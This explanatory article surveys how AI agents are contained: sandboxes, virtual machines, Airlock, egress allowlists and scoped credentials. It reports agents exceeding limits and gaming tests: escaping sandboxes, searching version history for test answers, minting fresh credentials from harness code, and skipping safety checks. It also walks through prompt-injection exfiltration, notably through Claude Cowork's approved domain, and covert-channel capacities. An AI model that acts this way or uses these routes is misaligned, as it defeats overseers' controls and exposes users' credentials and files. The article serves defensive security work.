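# Containment of AI agents, from sandboxes to the checked release of outputs

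## What it means to contain an AI agent

Containment of an AI agent means limiting its effects on the world by methods that do not depend on the agent's own good behavior. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. A chatbot that only answers can mislead its user, but an agent can also delete the user's files or post them somewhere. The methods of containment come mostly from ordinary computer security: restricted execution environments, network filters, limits on which passwords and keys the agent can reach, and checks on what it sends out. Much of the theory goes back to two American studies from 1972 and 1973, when many users had begun sharing the same computers and wanted to run programs they did not trust.

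### One task from end to end

Suppose a developer asks an agent to read through a code repository, correct one settings file and email a short report to a colleague. The model itself only produces text. Around it sits the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's loop, passes on its tool calls and holds its settings. The tools carry out the calls, ideally inside a sandbox, which is an execution environment with restricted access to files, processes and networks. The sandbox runs on a host machine, and a network joins the host to everything else. The task then goes roughly like this:

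1. The harness sends the developer's request, its own standing instructions and a list of tools to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, **data has already left** the developer's machine.
2. The model returns text that asks for a tool call, say to read the repository's README file. The text has no effect until the harness turns it into a command. NIST, the US standards institute, locates the distinctive risks of agents at this joint, where developers combine model outputs with the functions of software.
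3. A tool reads the file, and the harness adds the contents to its next message to the model. The contents leave by the same route as the request did. Something has also come in: words that a stranger may have written.
4. A tool writes the corrected settings file. If the sandbox holds its own copy of the repository, the change stays there until someone copies it out. If the developer has shared a host folder with the sandbox, **the edit is already an effect on the host**, and other programs may later load that file with the developer's full rights.
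5. The email tool sends the report. It needs a credential for the mail account and a connection to a mail server, so **traffic leaves the sandbox for another machine**, which security engineers call egress. The choice of recipient, the wording and any attachment can all carry information.
6. The agent tells the developer that it has finished, and **the developer acts on that message**, perhaps by accepting the change.

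There are fainter exits too, such as how long the job took and how much computing it used.

Products differ in which parts of an agent run inside the sandbox, and the choice affects both reliability and security. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a desktop agent called Claude Cowork. Its harness loop at first ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), next to the code the agent wrote. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable, so the engineers moved the loop out to the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic judges that this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. But the engineers also moved locally installed tool servers to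 the host, and the virtual machine no longer restricts those servers because it limits only what runs inside it.

### Alignment, monitoring and control

Containment limits what an AI agent can do. Alignment concerns what the agent aims at, so an aligned agent would not try to send the developer's passwords to a stranger. Monitoring means watching what the agent does so that someone can step in. After a security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Pacing model development* similarly distinguishes monitoring, which detects concerning behaviour, from alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and from security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect.

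Timing is one practical difference. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause can cut short a long intrusion, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

The distinction between monitoring and containment is less clear when a monitor can block an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second model approves or refuses commands in place of the user. The second model acts as a checkpoint, but about 17% of the agent's overeager actions get past it, and Anthropic describes it as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. A sandbox with no network connection has no comparable miss rate. A bug or a wrong setting can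 still let the agent connect, but a more persuasive agent does not make that failure more likely.

Containment is part of AI control, the wider study of measures meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them. Researchers also design control protocols, which use trusted models and human reviewers to help get useful work from an untrusted model.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by origin: the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

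Misuse by the user includes both malice and carelessness. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The defences trained into the model offered little protection because they rely on what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

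The model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had not captured. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is better at finding a way around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

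Outside attackers can use conventional methods against the harness or the sandbox. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. NIST calls this agent hijacking when the instructions lead the agent into harmful actions. The README in the developer's repository could contain such instructions, and a malware scan of the tool that fetches it would find nothing wrong, because only the text is malicious. Training helps a good deal. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, roughly 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was around 5–6%, and an attacker on the open internet can usually make that many attempts.

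Other classifications divide the threats differently. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) groups injected instructions with poisoned training data, and has separate categories for models with deliberately planted backdoors and for uncompromised models that misbehave anyway. It has no category for the user. These differences matter to whoever has to repair the model, but much less at the boundary, where the phished employee, the overeager model and the poisoned README can all produce the same outgoing request with the same file attached. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, none of the three can send them out. Containment should therefore hold against all three, and a design that works only after someone has diagnosed the cause is relying on something other than containment.

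The user often decides which folders and accounts the agent can access, so a boundary holds against a careless or malicious user only if somebody else, such as a company's administrator, sets it. A boundary also doesn't prevent harm done through permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to edit a settings file can ruin it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Security researchers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, so the customer cannot simply deny access, but the service might leak it to the program's owner. Unlike bad results, which give the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a way to confine an *arbitrary* program, whatever its author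 intended.

A program is confined if it keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He then described ways for data to escape. Some use storage, as when the program writes a file that its owner can read later. Others use a legitimate output, such as the customer's bill. The owner must receive a copy, and the program can encode the customer's data in the amount.

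A bill that can take any of *N* values can leak at most log₂ *N* bits. If the service may charge any sum from one cent to 100 dollars, there are 10,000 possible bills, and each can leak a little over 13 bits. With ten fixed prices, each bill can leak about 3.3 bits.

Lampson's last group he named covert channels: paths that nobody intended for passing information at all. A service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from the machine's speed. Noise does not cure this. As long as the effect is above zero, a suitable code will get the message through, though perhaps very slowly. (In Lampson's terms the bill is a legitimate channel. Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly and include many of his storage examples.)

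He offered two remedies. The first removes the channel by letting the customer determine what goes into it. The customer computes the bill from the service's published prices, and the service may refuse the job if it disagrees, as with an industrial purchase order. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk operations. Because this can be inefficient, the second remedy accepts some leakage and limits the channel's capacity, as the ten fixed prices do. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that a single well-chosen bit can do great damage, so limiting the number of bits does not automatically limit the harm.

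The emailed report in the developer's task is like the bill, a legitimate output that the contained program writes and that has to leave the sandbox. The first remedy is hard to apply, because a developer who could work out the report beforehand would not need the agent. The remaining options are to restrict the report's form or to have something outside the sandbox check it.

### The reference monitor and a yardstick

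A checker of that sort has to be trustworthy itself. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumed a malicious user with every right to log in and write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, which compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, called the working mechanism a device for "containment of programs in execution". It must meet three requirements:

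- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- **It must always be invoked.** Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- **It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.** Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson showed how a real system fell short of all three. The hardware of one Honeywell mainframe kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system ran mostly with that check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Nor was the system tamperproof, since teams hired to break in had succeeded several times. Anderson wrote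 that even when such a team fails, the security state of the system is unknown.

The third requirement concerns what engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For an agent, this includes the host's operating system, whatever enforces the sandbox, the network filter, and any part of the harness that can grant exceptions. It should not include the model, because a guarantee that depends on the model behaving well is a guarantee about alignment rather than containment.

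Anderson's requirements govern the checkpoint, and Lampson's analysis adds a demand about what gets past it. Together they give a four-part yardstick for strong containment:

1. Every effect of the agent passes through a reference monitor.
2. Neither the agent nor anything it runs can alter the monitor or its settings.
3. The monitor, with everything it relies on, is small enough to verify.
4. The designers have accounted for every remaining output. The monitor passes only outputs of a kind it can check, and any hidden capacity left over has a known limit.

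This combination is this reference's own; neither Lampson nor Anderson proposed it. No one should expect a system to pass the fourth part perfectly. Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The test is more useful for finding where a system falls short than for certifying that it is contained.

The developer's agent has a sandbox, one shared folder and a filter on outgoing mail. The first part fails if a tool server runs on the host with no check of its own. The second fails if the harness keeps its settings in the folder that the agent may edit. The third is a matter of degree, because operating systems are large, though years of attacks have tested the common ones far more than a product team's new code. The fourth fails outright, because the report is free prose and no filter can establish everything that a page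 of prose might convey. A report limited to one of ten fixed verdicts would come close to passing, because it could carry at most about 3.3 bits, but the colleague would learn little from it.

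## Isolating the agent's computation

Like any program, the commands run by the developer's agent rely on the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and send data over a network. Programs request these operations through system calls. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a flaw in how it handles one system call can give an attacker control of the host. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls and in how much else the agent's code shares with the host.

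The order in this table, from weakest to strongest, is approximate, because a careless setting can undo any of these methods.

| Method | Shared with the host | What has to work correctly | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | The kernel and the hardware | The host kernel, and rules that fit the program | The host |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | The host kernel, the container software and its settings | The host and every other container on it |
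| User-space kernel | The hardware and, indirectly, a short list of host system calls | The user-space kernel, with the host kernel as a second barrier | The user-space kernel's own limited rights; the host only if the second barrier fails too |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the devices that the host simulates | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor | The host and its other virtual machines |
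| Separate hardware | A narrow connection for requests | The hardware that checks the requests, and its operators | Whatever the checking hardware can reach |
| Air gap | The building, its power and its cooling | Physical security, and the people who carry data across | Usually a slow leak |

### Process restrictions and containers

On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls a program may make, and Landlock limits the files it may open. The Mac's equivalent is Seatbelt. Such restrictions add little overhead, which matters because agents often run a scrap of Python that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and a container adds a lot of overhead to so short a job. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that uses these restrictions to confine agent code, without administrator rights and with a target startup time under 10 milliseconds. Its design goals also include holding back a program's file changes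 until someone has previewed them, so the developer could look at the corrected settings file before accepting or discarding it.

Under a system call filter, the agent's code still makes its calls to the host's own kernel, which also enforces the filter. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". An engineer can write a strict filter for a program if they know which calls it needs, but an agent keeps writing new programs, and a filter that lets most of them work has to leave most of the kernel exposed.

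A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the process list and the network. Containers are convenient and familiar to most engineers, but they share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container manager Kubernetes, treats ordinary containers as too weak for agent-generated code because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, frontier models also broke out often from containers with common configuration mistakes, and sometimes succeeded in harder scenarios. None solved the hardest scenarios, and every success relied on a publicly known flaw.

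Methods that share the host's kernel are hard to rank. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on the Mac, accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines but does not say the same of Seatbelt. Seatbelt also shares the host's kernel, but the kernel enforces a policy on each program. A fair comparison would depend on the attack considered and on how well each product implements its method.

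### A second kernel

gVisor puts a kernel of its own between the agent's code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements the Linux system calls from scratch. Suppose a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its private table and answers, and the host kernel never receives the request. Other requests do need the host's help, for example when one process waits for data from another. The Sentry then makes a host call of its own and does not forward the program's. It also runs under a strict filter. Unless an administrator turns on host networking, it can't create network sockets on the host. Depending on the configuration, it either opens files itself or relies on a separate helper process to open them.

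To take over the host, an attacker must break the Sentry and then the Linux kernel, which share no code. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that kernel exploits rely on.

The Sentry reduces compatibility and slows some operations. Programs inside the sandbox can't use Linux features that the Sentry lacks, and *Sandlock* mentions trouble with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, while the model behind the agent takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading a file from start to finish took about 20–40% longer. Nobody noticed these delays because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. The slowdown would probably be noticeable for a coding agent that compiles large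 programs.

A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a whole simulated computer with its own kernel. Even if the agent's code takes complete control of that kernel, it is still inside the virtual machine. Execution passes to the host only at certain events, which a program called the hypervisor handles. The traditional drawback is the overhead of reserving memory and starting a full operating system each time. MicroVMs reduce this overhead by leaving out most of the simulated hardware, which also gives an attacker fewer devices to probe. Amazon runs customers' code in a microVM called Firecracker, as do E2B and Vercel, which host sandboxes for agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026) starts a fresh Firecracker machine for every job and connects it to the host only through channels the host has chosen.

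The protection a virtual machine offers depends on what the host has to simulate for it. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that simulating a device can take more complicated code than a simple system call, and that the program supporting the virtual machine often runs without a sandbox. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its developers have a reason to stress this, but recent evidence supports them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who saw a cyber-capable model succeed against an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that such a machine cannot contain the agent. However, a reader quotes a further passage in which the agent failed to escape from Firecracker. That result favours small device models, but it doesn't show that Firecracker is safe against the next model or a longer attempt.

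Neither method closes the covert channels that Lampson described. Sandboxes on one machine still compete for the same processor, and gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that the same host memory can back files in several sandboxes at once.

### Separate hardware

Virtual machines and their hypervisor normally take turns on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the core's caches and in the circuits that predict which instruction comes next, and a program can detect some of these traces by timing its own work. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores, with no wire connecting the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

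To use a network card or a disk, the model would write a request into a small region of memory shared with the hypervisor cores, then interrupt one of those cores. That core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself and writes back the result. The hypervisor cores can also pause the model's cores, read their memory or switch them off, and they prevent the model from adding new executable code. Physical measures back up these controls, including a mechanism that disconnects the network cables and, in the extreme, flooding the data centre. Important changes need a vote among several administrators.

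The sandboxes above confine the code that an agent runs, but the model itself usually runs on a provider's servers, outside the sandbox. Guillotine would confine the model's own computation, which matters if the concern is a model that copies itself or attacks the machines it runs on.

The proposal is weakest in how it judges what is "acceptable". Mickens and colleagues leave that judgment to a misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box and count as part of the trusted computing base. The hypervisor around it could be small enough to verify, but a detector that has to recognise malicious intent in arbitrary requests would be neither small nor easy to specify. The design would therefore still fail Anderson's third requirement in the component that controls what gets out.

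### Air gaps

An air-gapped machine has no network connection to the outside. Air-gapping an agent requires isolating the model as well as the sandbox, because an agent that sends its prompts to a provider's servers is still connected to the outside.

Data can still cross the boundary through radio, sound, light, power lines, pipes and cooling water. The most systematic recent survey of these channels, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), considers inspectors under an international treaty who watch a data centre whose owner may have hidden transmitters in it. A contained agent has no accomplice to install a transmitter unless it recruits one, so figures for unmodified computers are more relevant. Researchers have sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using the radio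 emissions of ordinary memory chips, and 1,000 bits per second over a power line using only software. Both methods need a receiver on the other side.

The defence rests on a limit from information theory. A channel with frequency bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and noise power *N* can carry at most

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second. Lampson was right that noise never brings this to zero, but shielding weakens the signal, jamming raises the noise, and together they can make *C* very small. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. That sounds extreme, but some existing metal enclosures already weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

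A three-week survey by MIRI concludes that guards, shielding, jamming and unannounced inspections could limit hidden transmission to a few thousand bits per second, for under 1% of the price of the computers. At 5,000 bits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, while copying out a 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. Such an air gap would therefore protect a model's weights much better than it would protect a password.

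People also carry things across air gaps, usually on purpose, because the work inside is worthless until somebody outside can use it.

### What a verified kernel proves

Most of these methods rest on software that nobody has analysed completely. Anderson found the operating system of a 1970s mainframe too big for a complete analysis, and today's kernels are far bigger. The notable exception is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only a few essential jobs and leaves the rest to ordinary programs.

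A computer has checked every part of the proof, which shows that seL4's C code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes. In some configurations, the proof also shows that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The specification prevents one program from changing another's data without permission, blocking its access to resources, or learning its secrets. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* proved the protection of secrets for all 8,830 lines of C then in the kernel. The seL4 project reports no functional error in verified code since 2009, when it finished the correctness proof. Unverified configurations and the unverified code that starts the system have had defects.

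seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code lie outside the proof. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent, or have verified drivers. Someone must also set the system up correctly: if the configuration gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the proof offers neither of them any protection.

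The largest omission is timing. One program can fill the processor's caches in a pattern that another detects by measuring how fast it runs, which makes the caches a covert channel in Lampson's sense. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes what is needed to prove that seL4 prevents this. The kernel must either give each program its own portion of every cache, or clear the cache between programs and wait for a fixed time so that the clearing itself reveals nothing. An earlier study found that the Intel-type and Arm processors it examined lacked some of the necessary instructions. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich has them, and the proof is under way. Preventing the leak therefore depends partly on hardware, and changes to the kernel can't add what is missing from the computers people already own.

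Sison describes another gap, between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A programmer who wants to verify a network filter has to rely on the reference manual's English explanations of what each system call does. For calls that wait for another program to act, nobody has yet proved that these explanations match the formal specification.

This limits how much an agent would gain from seL4 today. The developer's agent needs compilers, a version-control system and a shell, which in practice means running a complete Linux system in a virtual machine on top of the kernel. The project lists multicore operation and Intel's virtualisation features among its unverified configurations. The filter on outgoing mail would need its own proof.

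### Keeping the supervisor out of reach

A strong boundary is of little use if the rules are on the agent's side of it. Microsoft learned this with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services and acts on them. In the first design, the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code all shared one machine. Coding assistants commonly have this layout, which is more tolerable there because a person is watching.

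During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired. The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but its source code was on a disk the agent could read. The agent used what it found there to obtain a new credential, which it kept for later. A researcher unwittingly completed the login. In another case, the agent had no tool for interpreting a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The prompt had told it not to do such things, but the network did not block the request. Neither case involved an attacker.

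A checking routine inside the same environment wouldn't have solved the problem. It could inspect each command before it ran, but the agent could read, alter or stop the routine. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof applies here to an adversary skilled at reading source code.

Microsoft split the system so that the model's reasoning loop and the harness now run in a trusted environment, while the code and tools run in a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow interface connects the two. Its engineers chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel. The agent may install packages and start any program inside its microVM. The rules, the platform's secrets and the control of network traffic stay outside the microVM, and the boundary blocks outgoing connections by default, so the connection fails if the agent tries to send the screenshot.

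Microsoft's engineers still find ways around the monitor. In one recent case, the system blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could achieve the same effect by another route that bypassed the check. Moving the rules out of the agent's reach makes the monitor harder to tamper with but doesn't ensure that every route passes through it, so somebody has to keep testing for routes that don't.

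### Airlock: a second machine for the rules

Microsoft's design still trusts the host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already taken over its virtual machine, including its kernel, and that the host's operating system may be helping it.

The design uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host. The workload machine holds the agent and its tools, and the Airlock machine holds the supervisor, which applies the user's rules. The workload machine cannot use a network card or disk directly. It has one device for connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. The trusted firmware allows the workload machine to share memory only with the Airlock machine, and nobody can change this restriction while the system runs.

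When the developer's agent sends its report, the attempt plays out like this:

1. A helper process next to the agent catches the request for a connection and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the destination with the user's list of permitted ones.
3. If the destination is on the list, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network card and relays the data.
4. The agent holds only a fake password for services that need one. The supervisor puts in the real one on the way out, and only for an approved request.

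The helper is untrusted because it is on the agent's side. An agent that takes control of it can invent requests, but the supervisor checks these like any others. Similarly, the Airlock machine provides the workload machine's files, even its main file system, and applies the file rules to everything on the agent's side, including the kernel.

The Airlock machine also keeps a log in which each record includes a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, so later changes can be detected. It sends copies to an append-only service that Microsoft runs in its cloud. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the service has its record. File accesses and some lesser network traffic don't wait, so an attacker who took over the Airlock machine could erase the last few seconds of those records. Older records would survive, but the machine would no longer enforce any restrictions.

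Judged by the four criteria, this design does well on mediation and tamper resistance but less well on size. The project adds only about 12,600 lines of code, but the trusted side also includes the processor's firmware, a complete Linux kernel and the supervisor, Nvidia's OpenShell software.

The costs depend heavily on what one measures:

| Measurement | Compared with | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|---|
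| Signal and reply between the two machines | 38.5 microseconds, when the host passes the signals on | 9.9 microseconds |
| Data throughput over a socket | Two processes in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| File access in general | Direct access to the disk | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | Direct access to the disk | Throughput 35% lower, delay 2.5 times as long |
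| Whole agent task, no log | 85.7 seconds, everything in one virtual machine | 91.4 seconds |
| Whole agent task, with the log | 91.4 seconds, Airlock without the log | 95.0 seconds |

The faster signalling is an improvement over another way of linking two virtual machines, but a system with only one would not need the signals. Task times are more informative for agent work. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, and the tasks took 7% longer overall with Airlock. That figure is rough, because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run and the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, which can only be chance. Most of the time was spent waiting for the model, which hid much of the local slowdown. Time spent on the local machine alone rose by 33%.

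All of these numbers come from a Radxa development board that lacks the protective hardware the design relies on. No commercial processor with Arm's version of that hardware was available, so software on the board imitated it. The team used a separate emulator to check that the system works. The measurements are therefore estimates of the system's speed, and the argument for its security is based on an analysis of the design.

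### What the boundary lets through

Airlock's stated guarantees exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, and denial of service. Some covert channels also remain. The workload machine must still contact the host for a few device settings, and an agent colluding with the host could encode data in the values or timing of those contacts, or in its use of the processor.

Two further exclusions matter more in everyday use: the misuse of services that the user has authorised, and the correctness of the agent's outputs. Microsoft had an example of each, and its new boundary would have stopped neither. While investigating a fault, the agent found a password that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the password in its findings and saved it to its memory, with a note never to use it. The agent had permission to read the repository and to write findings. Another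 time, it was told to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one that had turned out well. It acted through a path that the approval policy did not cover, without stealing a credential or getting past the network rules.

The same thing can happen in the developer's task. Airlock can ensure that the report goes only to the permitted mail server and log when the connection opens. But if the agent finds a password in the repository and includes it in the report, the report still goes out.

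## Controlling network access, credentials and data volume

A filter on outgoing traffic can restrict where a report may go, which account may send it and how much data may go out with it. These restrictions don't require a judgment about what the agent was trying to do, and they are easier to enforce than a check for passwords in the middle of the report, which are hard for a filter to recognise.

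### The route of one request

Under a default-deny policy, the sandbox starts with no network access and can make only the connections that someone has expressly permitted. The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, works only if its author has thought of every bad one. Default-deny also has to cover the lookups that turn a server's name into a numerical address, because the name is sent to an outside machine and could carry data out.

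In Airlock, the developer's report goes through a helper beside the agent, called the broker, to the OpenShell supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues also describe a fence around the sandbox, which closes every network path except the one to the supervisor. The supervisor's list of permitted destinations is an allowlist, and for approved requests the supervisor acts as a proxy, or go-between. Different information is available at each point:

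| Point on the route | What someone could check there | What a check there would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, next to the agent | The destination the program asks for | Anything an agent in control of the broker has falsified |
| Fence around the sandbox | Whether the traffic is going to the supervisor | The final destination and the contents |
| Allowlist | The name of the destination | Which of its functions the agent will use, and whose account |
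| Proxy that adds the credential | The whole request, including the recipient and the text | Whether the developer wanted to send that text |
| Mail provider | The account, the recipient and the text | Whether the developer or the agent wrote the message |

Web traffic normally travels encrypted from the program that sends it to the server that receives it, so a proxy in between can read little beyond the server's name and the size and timing of the messages. To add a credential, the proxy has to change the request itself. Engineers therefore configure the sandbox to accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts the request, edits it and encrypts it again for the mail provider. This is called a man-in-the-middle proxy, after the attack that works the same way. It belongs in the trusted computing base because every secret in the session passes through it in readable form.

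### What an allowlist entry permits

An allowlist entry permits every function the agent can reach at the listed destination. Anthropic therefore calls an entry a "capability grant", though it once treated its own allowlist as a list of places the agent may talk to.

Most destinations have functions that the person who approved them didn't consider. A code-hosting site that a developer approves for downloads also accepts uploads, comments and new public projects. A search engine's operator receives any text the agent puts in a query. Even when the agent only fetches a page, it can put a secret in the address it requests. A permitted package service played a part in OpenAI's escapes of 2026. The operator of an approved site can also add functions at any time, which expands the agent's access without any change to the list of approved sites.

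A narrower rule would name the function and the account as well as the destination. For the developer's task, it might permit sending mail from the developer's account to one colleague. The proxy can enforce this rule because it has the decrypted request. However, someone has to write such rules for every service, and they break when a service changes the format of its requests, which is a good reason to keep the list of allowed services short.

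### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine, launched with an allowlist that by default limited outbound web traffic to certain domains. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes this limit as protection against prompt injections that send users' data away. The list included Anthropic's API domain because Cowork has to call the model to function.

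In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that files could leave through that domain. The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with the agent. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key (a credential for programs) for the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, the agent read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage.

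The proxy had checked that the destination was on the list, but not whose account the request was for. Nothing broke out of the virtual machine, and in Anthropic's words "the sandbox worked perfectly". The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack needed no human approval at any point. PromptArmor first tried it on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but it also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then the most capable. In the Opus test, the malicious file was an integration guide that a user had uploaded while building an AI tool, and customer data left through the same domain. Logs would have been little help afterwards because, as Anthropic remarks about poisoned tool results in general, the record shows only a successful, authorised call.

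Anthropic fixed the vulnerability with a man-in-the-middle proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's domain. When a Cowork session starts, the virtual machine receives a session token, a temporary credential that identifies the session. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key even though it goes to the same domain. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

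Anthropic presents the flaw as a risk it had missed, but PromptArmor attributes the attack to "known-but-unresolved isolation flaws" in Claude's code execution environment, which suggests that somebody had reported the weakness before the release.

Anthropic also takes the case as a warning about custom components, because its own proxy failed while the hypervisor, gVisor and system call filters in its products had been dependable. New code deserves that suspicion, but in this case the proxy correctly applied a mistaken rule. A filter tested for decades would have passed the same request if given the same list.

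The new proxy's position is also debatable. It runs inside the virtual machine because software there can identify where a request started, while Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But this puts the proxy on the agent's side of the boundary. Anthropic acknowledges that only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control inside it, and the proxy is probably not one of them. A separate machine that enforced the rules, as in Airlock, would have the same information about where requests come from, because the agent's machine has no other way out, and it would be much harder to tamper with.

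### Credentials the agent can use but not copy

Anyone with a copy of a password can use it from anywhere, even after the sandbox is gone. Engineers can reduce the damage by limiting what a credential permits (its scope) and how long it works. A credential for the developer's task might permit reading one repository and expire after an hour. A thief who stole it could do much less than one who stole the developer's main password, which might give access to every project in the account until someone noticed. Narrow scope also lets a company use agents more widely. Anthropic notes that it can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data.

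Giving a credential a short lifetime helps only if the agent can't renew it. When the GitHub credential of Microsoft's SRE agent expired, the agent used the harness's source code to get another. The system that issues new credentials therefore has to stay outside the sandbox.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords. The virtual machine gets only its own session token, which has reduced rights and can be revoked without affecting the user's login. But an agent or intruder in the virtual machine could still copy the token and use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

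OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder and adds the real credential outside the agent's environment. The agent's programs can read only their own memory and files, and what comes back over the network. If the credential is in none of those places, they cannot copy it, whatever the agent's motives or skill. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, the employee's cloud credentials were in a file that the agent could read. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the agent from sending them out, either file boundaries that put the credentials out of reach or a network filter that refused the outgoing request.

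The separation also limits the damage if the network filter fails. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock so that an agent still has none of the user's credentials if it reaches the network without going through the supervisor. The agent could send out whatever data it had, but it could not log in to the user's accounts.

The agent can still use a credential that it can't copy. The supervisor will add the developer's mail credential to any message the rules permit, including a misleading one. But because the agent has no copy, its access ends with the session. This protection fails if a service includes the credential in its reply, or if someone has left a secret where the agent works, such as the customer's password that Microsoft's agent found in a code repository.

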